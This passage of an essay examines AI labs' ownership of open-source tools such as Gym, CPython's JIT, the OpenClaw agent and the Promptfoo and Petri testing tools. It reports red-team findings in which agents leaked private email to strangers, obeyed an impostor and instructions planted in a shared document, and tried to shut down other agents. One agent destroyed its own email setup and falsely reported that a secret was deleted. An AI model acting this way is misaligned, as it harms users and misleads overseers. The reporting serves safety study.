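In early 2021 OpenAI gave control of the Gym repository to a team of volunteers who had built a similar toolkit called PettingZoo. They found that Gym often failed to install. They fixed bugs throughout the code, removed parts that depended on long-abandoned software and wrote the first full documentation website. By their account, they did much more development in under two years than Gym had received in the previous five.

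Some of the problems affected research results. An attempt in an environment can end because the program has finished or failed, or because time has run out. A learning program should expect no further reward in the first case, but in the second it should estimate what it would have earned by continuing. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that Gym did not clearly separate the two cases. In its example, a program driving a simulated racing car treats the end of the last lap as final, and so may learn to cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later.

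In October 2022 the volunteers moved their work to Gymnasium, a fork owned by the new foundation. They wanted a neutral owner for a tool that a whole field relied on, and "additional permissions" for developing and releasing it. OpenAI had evidently not handed over everything, though the announcement doesn't specify what was missing. Of the eight rights in the Tablepull example, the volunteers had the right to merge changes but probably lacked some of the administrative rights or release keys.

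The fork succeeded because the people who knew the code all moved together and OpenAI had no plans to compete with them. Apart from its name, the first version was identical to the latest Gym, so most users had to change only one line of their programs. The front page of *Gym* now has instructions to switch to Gymnasium. *PyFlyt* (2023), a toolkit for simulated drones, lists several popular libraries that had moved by the following spring. Towers and colleagues come from more than ten institutions, so Gymnasium depends much less on one employer than Gym did.

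Gym is the closest precedent for a frontier lab losing interest in a tool, and the outcome was good. However, researchers had to live with a neglected tool for years before the Farama Foundation took it over. The foundation relied on volunteers and was asking for donations to hire its main developers. A replacement team for uv would face a harder job, because uv has to keep up with Python's packaging rules and thousands of other people's packages. Anthropic would notice neglect of Bun sooner than OpenAI noticed neglect of Gym, as long as Claude Code still runs on Bun.

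### Microsoft's cuts to Faster CPython

CPython is the standard program for running Python code. In 2020 one of its developers, Mark Shannon, drafted a plan to make it five times faster. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, thought this was too much for one volunteer and persuaded his employer, Microsoft, to pay for it. According to Microsoft (2022), the resulting team had six engineers, including van Rossum. Python 3.14 was about 20–40% faster than version 3.10, the last version without the project's work.

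In May 2025 Microsoft ended its support and laid off most of the team. BornCity's *Layoffs at Microsoft also affect veteran developers* names Shannon among them and reports that some heard the news on their way to a meeting of Python's developers. The cuts were part of a much larger round of layoffs, which Microsoft attributed to "organizational changes" (Fortune, 2025). Nothing suggests the team had done poor work. Companies had also abandoned earlier attempts to speed up Python. Bite Code's *What's up Python?* lists Google's, which ended in 2011, and Dropbox's, which lost its funding in 2017.

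Microsoft controlled none of CPython's names, accounts or release keys, so the project lost only working time and some equipment when the company left. The laid-off developers could still merge changes. In the forum thread *Community Stewardship of Faster CPython*, Shannon wrote that he expected "business as usual" for the next few months, perhaps a little slower. The others kept meeting regularly and looked for a way to move the machines that measured Python's speed to the non-profit behind the language.

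The least finished part was a just-in-time compiler, or JIT, which translates frequently used parts of a program into machine code while it runs. The JIT often made Python slower in the two versions the team had built with Microsoft's support. *Python 3.15's JIT is now back on track* (Jin, 2026) describes how the developers continued without their main sponsor. Jin, a volunteer, split the work into small tasks with detailed instructions, so that a C programmer who had never worked on a JIT could do one. Eleven people contributed to one group of tasks, and the number of regular contributors to the part that optimises code rose from two to four.

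By March 2026 the JIT made Python 11–12% faster on recent Macs and 5–6% faster on ordinary Linux machines. The developers had met their goal for Macs more than a year early. They had also aimed for two active maintainers for each of the JIT's three parts, so that no part would depend on one person. But Jin credits much of the success to luck and doubts that it would have happened if any one of five people had been missing. The speed tests ran on four machines in the closet of Savannah Ostrowski, one of the five.

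In June 2026 Python's elected board, the Steering Council, stopped new work on the JIT in the main version of CPython. *An announcement from the Steering Council regarding the JIT project* gave the developers six months to get a formal proposal accepted, including a plan for long-term maintenance, or the code would have to be removed. One JIT developer replied that the project could lose its new contributors because of the pause. He wrote that full-time developers could continue in a separate copy, but volunteers couldn't really do so, because the JIT had to change along with the rest of CPython.

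*PEP 836* (Ostrowski, Jin and Bucher, 2026), a proposal for CPython's JIT submitted in July, described a mix of volunteers and paid contributors, mainly from Arm, FastAPI Labs and OpenAI. *Pythonの実験JITが消えるまでに起きたこと* (technews, 2026) reports that the council found some of the answers unconvincing, including those on security and on testing with popular packages. Ostrowski withdrew the proposal in October, saying the group didn't have the capacity to meet the council's standard. *Issue #759* (PyCoder's Weekly, 2026) confirms that the JIT will be removed from CPython's main version, but anyone may continue it elsewhere.

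Microsoft's exit is only part of the explanation. The council's questions about maintenance, security and compatibility dated from the JIT's first written proposal, and they were unsettled even then, when Microsoft was still paying the team. But six full-time engineers would have had more time to answer them. Python's independence protected its earlier speed gains and its maintainers' rights, but did not guarantee a future for an unfinished feature that needed several years of skilled work.

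### What would have helped

Each case lacked a different protection. Rust already had contributors at many companies, so it mainly needed to reassure newcomers. The Rust Foundation was formed six months after the layoffs. If Mozilla had transferred the trademarks and domains before it cut the team, people choosing a language that autumn would have had less reason to worry. It's hard to say how many more would have chosen Rust.

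OpenAI should have transferred Gym completely and earlier, for example by handing over the name and every permission in 2019, while Gym still installed properly. The volunteers might then have avoided a fork, and thousands of projects would not have had to change their code. Written release instructions would also have helped the volunteers, who had never worked at OpenAI.

For Faster CPython, the names and keys were already safe, and good documentation made the speed tests easier to set up again elsewhere. Committed funding would have helped most. With a year's paid notice, the team could have finished the JIT proposal or at least handed the work over properly. Having more companies employ the engineers would have helped too. Arm's loan of a test machine was useful, but it could not replace several engineers.

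A participant in the forum thread on OpenAI's purchase of Astral compared it with Microsoft's funding of Faster CPython and saw no reason to get angry when a company's investment "inevitably ends". That attitude is sensible if the project can carry on afterwards, as Python could because Microsoft had never owned it. Astral and Bun lack that independence, and their buyers' promises don't cover what happens if the lab stops supporting them.

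A lab could fix this while it still cares about the tool. It could promise that if it stops maintaining Bun or uv, it will give the repository, package name and trademark to a foundation and pay two maintainers for another year. Two salaries are a small expense for Anthropic or OpenAI. The lab might hesitate because a competitor could end up leading the project, but the promise would only take effect once the lab no longer wanted to maintain it.

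Users can't easily check whether release instructions work until someone needs them. At Tablepull, Marek could publish one release a year from Ines's notes, without asking her for help. If he gets stuck, she can correct the notes while she still works there.

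## Whether lab backing makes AI tools safer

Suppose Marek runs an OpenClaw agent on his laptop and lets it read and answer his email. An attacker could take control of the agent through a bug in OpenClaw's code. Even if the code has no bugs, the agent could send Marek's bank details to a stranger who asks for them. To find out which company's model makes that mistake least often, Marek needs a test he can trust.

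A tool can become safer in one of these respects and not in the others. Lab money can help find and fix bugs, as it did for PHP. That doesn't show whether lab backing keeps agents within their users' wishes, or whether outsiders can still test a lab's models independently once the lab owns the testing tool.

### What a lab can add, and what it can spoil

A lab's most distinctive contribution is its knowledge of the model. Whether Marek's agent obeys the stranger depends largely on the model, and its developer can train it to treat an email as information rather than as an order. OpenClaw's maintainers can only add safeguards around whichever model the user chooses.

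A lab can also fund work that users rarely appreciate. If an agent asks permission before sending each email, some users will complain and others will turn the requests off. A volunteer who wants more users may leave them off by default, while a paid team with a reputation to protect can tolerate the complaints. The same team can delay a release until someone has tested it.

OpenClaw did some of this unpopular work in early 2026. Its maintainers tightened the lists of what an agent may do, and some features got worse for people who run one agent on one computer. Most of the changes protect against threats that arise when several people share an agent. Steinberger wrote in OpenClaw's April post on security that most users never face those threats, but companies now running OpenClaw in production do. Business users seem to have pushed the project to be more cautious than hobbyists would have.

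However, a lab also has products to launch. People want agents that act without repeated prompting, so every extra permission request makes the product a little less attractive. If Steinberger's team at OpenAI needs a feature in OpenClaw by a certain date, it will be reluctant to spend two more weeks on testing. Outsiders may also check the code less carefully if they assume that a rich company has already done so. This is a bigger concern when AI writes most of the code, as at Bun, because fewer people have read it.

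The other interests of a lab that owns a tool are harder to deal with than deadlines. The lab gains if a safeguard works best with its own models, or if a testing tool makes those models look good. It could design its tools to do both, even if it employs excellent security engineers.

Both arguments can be right about the same tool, so it is more useful to look at whom each safeguard protects. A safeguard that is on by default and works with every model protects far more people than one that users have to find, switch on and use with a particular lab's model.

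### How OpenClaw agents behaved before the hire

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of OpenClaw's behaviour before OpenAI hired Steinberger. The researchers set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own cloud machine, with an email account, files, a memory that lasted between conversations and the ability to run commands. The agents talked to people on Discord, a chat service. Four ran Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, two ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and none ran an OpenAI model.

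Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. According to Shapira's summary on the study's website, the agents were live from 2 to 17 February 2026, so the experiment was nearly over when Altman announced the hire on 15 February.

Many of the failures began when someone other than an agent's owner made a request. One agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox that contained its fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis refused to give a researcher the number, but sent him the whole email, unredacted, when he asked for that instead. The same researcher told another agent, Ash, that he was short of time and needed a list of recent emails. Ash gave him details of 124 emails, almost all unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine.

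Ash also mistook a researcher for its owner. The researcher had changed their Discord display name to match the owner's and written to Ash in a new channel, where it had no earlier messages to compare. Ash let the researcher rename it, overwrite its instructions and reassign administrator access.

In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher kept pressing and twice approved a drastic solution, Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the email still in the online mailbox. This may be the most worrying failure for an ordinary user, because anyone supervising an agent by reading its reports would have believed the job was done.

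The agents also behaved well in several cases. Ash rejected more than 14 attempts to give it hidden instructions, including some that the researchers had encoded or placed inside images. A researcher made the same suspicious request to Doug and Mira, the two agents running Claude. Doug noticed the repetition and warned Mira, and the two agreed to be more careful.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures can happen, which takes only one example. They did not try to measure how often the failures happen, so the results can't show whether OpenClaw was worse than other agents or whether Claude was safer than Kimi. Ash, which ran Kimi, appears in eight of the sixteen cases partly because people tested it most.

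### Steinberger's objection

Steinberger complained in the April post that the researchers had disabled OpenClaw's guardrails, given the agents broad access to commands and used no sandbox, a closed-off space that limits what a program can reach. He argued that they then wrote up the results as if any new user would get the same. He also said they had ignored OpenClaw's rule of one trusted person per agent.

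In their February text, the researchers listed unrestricted command access as one of their own choices but didn't mention that it went against OpenClaw's advice. In a revised version, they acknowledge this and add that their settings differed from the defaults, that OpenClaw's security guidance warns against sharing an agent, and that the result was "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". The revision seems to be their only public reply.

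Steinberger is right that the original could have given readers the wrong idea of a normal installation. He is less convincing about the sandbox, because each agent ran on a separate cloud machine, away from anyone's personal files. It was therefore more isolated than an OpenClaw agent installed on a laptop with the sandbox off.

His objection also explains some failures better than others. An agent with full administrator rights can do more damage when it runs a bad command. But Jarvis only needed to read email and answer messages to leak the bank details, which any email assistant must be able to do. The rule about one trusted person would have prevented this leak, since the researcher could not have messaged Jarvis on Discord. But it wouldn't fully protect Marek, because anyone who knows his address can get text to his agent by emailing him.

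A stranger can also reach an agent through a web page. In one case, a user persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules in an online document, then edited the document to add harmful instructions. Ash followed them and tried to shut down other agents. Shapira argues in a summary that no improvement in models will stop an agent from trusting a document that someone else controls. That is probably too pessimistic, since models can learn to be suspicious of such documents, but the risk is a good reason for safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement.

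### What OpenClaw has added, and who contributed it

OpenClaw had some safeguards before the hire and has added many since.

| Safeguard | Date | Contributor | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning of shared add-ons | By 9 February 2026, before the hire | VirusTotal, with a Google model | Everyone who downloads from ClawHub |
| Sandbox | Already an option in February, by Steinberger's account; stronger in late August | OpenClaw's maintainers; Nvidia gave engineering time for security | People who switch it on |
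| Keeping passwords out of prompts and logs | By 30 April, after the hire | OpenClaw's maintainers; Atlassian and others pressed for it | People who store passwords the new way |
| Guardian's check on each action | By 30 April, after the hire | OpenAI | People who run GPT models through Codex |
| Roles, approvals and audit records | Late August, after the hire | OpenClaw's maintainers; Atlassian and others pressed for auditing and identity controls | Mainly companies that set them up |

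The add-on scanner is an example of help a project can get without giving anyone a job or a share of control. ClawHub's add-ons, called skills, run with access to the user's tools and data. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, reported that hundreds of malicious skills had been circulating undetected. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, offered to help.

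When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub packs its files together and calculates a fingerprint of the package. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical package, it returns the earlier result. Otherwise, ClawHub sends VirusTotal the whole package, and a tool built on Google's Gemini model analyses what the code would do, such as downloading other programs or reading private data. ClawHub approves harmless skills automatically, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily in case one changes.

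When OpenClaw announced the scanner, it said the tool was "not a silver bullet". A skill can contain an ordinary English sentence that tells the agent to do something harmful, and the scanner may not flag it. False alarms have also been common. In the month before 30 April, the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues, and about 460 of them were appeals from people whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. VirusTotal has since made a separate add-on that watches the folders an agent uses and can block a suspicious file before it runs (VirusTotal, 2026).

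Guardian is OpenAI's clearest contribution to how an OpenClaw agent behaves. Steinberger's post describes two ways to run an agent without it: the user approves each request, or the agent does whatever it likes. Under the first option, Marek might have to approve fifty actions a day and would soon stop reading them. Guardian checks each action for him. Ideally, it would let the agent file a newsletter but stop it from forwarding a bank statement. OpenClaw hasn't published figures on how often Guardian is right.

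Users can get Guardian only by connecting OpenClaw to Codex and running one of OpenAI's GPT models, so those who prefer Claude or Kimi have to do without it. This may simply be because Guardian is part of Codex and OpenAI built it for its own models. But the restriction still gives OpenClaw users a safety reason to choose OpenAI, and OpenAI would have to do extra work to remove that advantage.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, deals more directly with the sharing problem. The owner of a conversation can decide whether a colleague may read it, suggest changes or take part. Someone with limited access needs an administrator's approval to become one. An impostor like Ash's would find this harder to get past, provided OpenClaw identifies people by account rather than display name.

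Assessing the release, Franzen concluded that OpenClaw increasingly has the features needed to address the security and isolation concerns that led people to build alternatives such as NanoClaw, but "not necessarily by default". A company with a security team will probably switch them on, but someone who installs OpenClaw at home may never learn that they exist.

Most of these changes came after February, but few came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI pays Steinberger, so it deserves some credit for anything he designed or pushed through. But the other companies had their own reasons to help, and they would probably have done much of this work even if he had stayed independent.

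Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, so how well the safeguards work is also unclear. A repeat could run the February and August versions of OpenClaw through the same sixteen situations, 50 times each, with default settings and the same model. If the agent leaked the bank details in 20 of 50 runs on the old version and 5 of 50 on the new one, the software changes would explain the improvement. A second test could run the August version with a GPT model and Guardian, with the same GPT model without Guardian, and with Claude, to show how much protection depends on choosing OpenAI.

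### Promptfoo under OpenAI

The question of independent testing is sharpest for Promptfoo, because OpenAI now owns a tool that its customers use to compare its models with its competitors'. Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer customers and is choosing between GPT and Claude. It writes a file that lists the two models, the agent's instructions and the rules for passing. Promptfoo sends both models the same 500 hostile messages, and another model, the grader, decides which replies were unsafe.

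Promptfoo's owner could bias this comparison without breaking anything and without any employee being dishonest. Its engineers could be slow to add a competitor's new model. They could write more attacks of the kind that OpenAI's models handle well. They could also wait three months to publish a new attack, by which time OpenAI's model would resist it but Claude would not.

The choice of grader could also skew results, because a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and a GPT grader could therefore favour GPT. TinyFish reported in its company newsletter about the sale that Promptfoo's default grader for attacks already ran on GPT-5. Promptfoo had therefore chosen it while still independent. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, according to its list of retirements. If Promptfoo still uses GPT-5 by default, an OpenAI employee will have to choose the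 replacement.

Promptfoo's founders promised more than OpenAI did. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting many companies' models, and D'Angelo also wrote on Hacker News, as dangelosaurus, that the licence would not change and that the team would keep reviewing outsiders' contributions and publishing releases. OpenAI (2026) said that it would keep building the open-source project while adding Promptfoo's technology to Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, but did not mention competitors' models. TechInformed also noted that OpenAI's public commitment was narrower.

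So far the founders have kept their word on the points that outsiders can check. In April, Promptfoo's GitHub page still showed the MIT licence and described the tool as "Used by OpenAI and Anthropic". By late November, Promptfoo's documentation page *Anthropic* listed Claude Fable 5.2 and the rest of Anthropic's current models, and explained how to run tests through an existing Claude Code login. That level of detail suggests that the team is not neglecting Anthropic.

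The biggest change affects OpenAI's own customers. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, a separate testing product on its platform, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Evals was due to close on 30 November. Customers who move have to rebuild their tests by hand, and OpenAI warns that some scores may differ.

This probably makes testing more independent in one way. Customers' tests used to be stored in OpenAI's dashboard, but each customer now keeps them in a file and can run them against any company's model. It also gives OpenAI a practical reason to maintain Promptfoo, much as Anthropic has with Bun. But more companies will now rely on OpenAI's tool to judge OpenAI's models, so a subtle bias in it would do more harm than before. When it was sold, Promptfoo already had 130,000 monthly active users and customers at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American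 companies.

Promptfoo's continued support for Claude doesn't show that it compares Claude and GPT fairly. To check, researchers could collect 1,000 replies from the two models and have people mark the unsafe ones without knowing which model wrote them. They could then compare those marks with the verdicts of a GPT grader and a Claude grader. A GPT grader that missed 10% of GPT's unsafe replies and 4% of Claude's would be biased toward GPT. Researchers could also compare how long Promptfoo took to support each lab's new models before and after the sale. TinyFish pointed out that nobody had announced a separation between the open-source project and OpenAI's paid product, and none appears to have followed.

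The bank can protect itself fairly easily by choosing a different grader, reading a sample of the replies and adding its own attacks. If it uses a GPT grader, Promptfoo has to send it Claude's replies, even though the tool itself runs on the bank's own computers.

Anthropic's controls on its models restrict outsiders more than ownership of Promptfoo does, and a neutral tool would not remove them. Promptfoo lists Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, but Anthropic gives only some organisations access to it. Everyone else gets the same error message as for a model that no longer exists. Anthropic's safety filters can also stop a reply before it is finished, so an outsider often tests the model and the filter together.

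### Inspect and Petri

The British government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, developed Inspect, an open-source platform for testing models. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) described it as a way to help people work together on safety tests, particularly in the public sector. Allaire led its development at the institute and had earlier worked on RStudio, a popular program for statisticians. A government institute has its own interests, such as good relations with the labs whose models it wants to examine, but it doesn't sell a model that competes with the ones it tests.

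Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. It tests what a model tends to do across many conversations, whereas Promptfoo mostly tests an application in development. One model, the auditor, plays the users and simulates the tools the tested model can call. The auditor might pose as a manager who asks an agent to hide a safety problem from customers. Anthropic's launch post explains that Petri then scores and summarises what the tested model did, so a researcher can try a new idea with a few minutes of work. The AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

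Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in testing AI. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) dates the handover to early May. Anthropic wrote that this would keep Petri "independent of any AI lab", so that people across the industry would regard its results as neutral and credible. The same reasoning counts against OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo, although Anthropic had little to lose by making the argument. Petri was a free research tool that Anthropic can still use for every new Claude model, whereas Promptfoo was a business with investors and customers.

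Petri 3.0, released with the handover, also makes outside testing easier. Users can now adjust the auditor separately from the model under test. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. But users still need capable models to act as auditor and judge, and many will rent those from a frontier lab. A researcher who tests Claude with Claude as the judge has the same problem as the bank with its GPT grader.

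Inspect may also have moved, at least in part. Anthropic's announcement lists it among Meridian's tools, alongside Petri and Scout. It isn't clear how Meridian and the AI Security Institute divide the work on Inspect, or who funds Meridian. If most of Meridian's money came from one or two labs, it would be in the same position as a foundation that relies on one donor. For now, anyone who distrusts OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo has at least two serious alternatives that no lab owns, which makes it riskier for OpenAI to bias Promptfoo's results.

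### Whether safety rules cover these tools

Government and lab rules for frontier AI mostly concern models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

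OpenAI has to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models, but owning Promptfoo or uv adds nothing to its duties because neither is a model. The law doesn't cover the OpenClaw Foundation, which has not trained a frontier model. If an OpenClaw agent leaked a user's bank details, the harm would fall far below the law's threshold, whichever model the agent ran.

If an OpenClaw agent used a GPT model to carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack without human supervision, OpenAI would probably have to report it under SB 53, because its model had materially contributed to the harm. If the same agent ran Kimi, OpenAI would have nothing to report under that law, even though it employs the person who leads OpenClaw.

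SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but apparently not who owns the testing software. A consultancy that tested a GPT model with Promptfoo's default attacks and a GPT grader could presumably count as an outside evaluator, even though OpenAI would control much of the test.

The labs' own frameworks have similar limits. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, as well as agent systems that substantially increase what AI can do. OpenClaw would be hard to fit into either group because it mostly coordinates existing models and the Foundation releases it. The framework also focuses on harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does cover open-source software, but its requirements address security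 flaws, not agents that misjudge what their owners want.

A lab could fill part of this gap voluntarily. Before each major OpenClaw release, OpenAI could pay an outside group to test the default installation with OpenAI's models and two competitors' models, and let the group publish the results. This would probably cost little compared with the inference OpenAI already donates. The tests would also show whether Guardian protects people as well as OpenClaw's users might assume it does.
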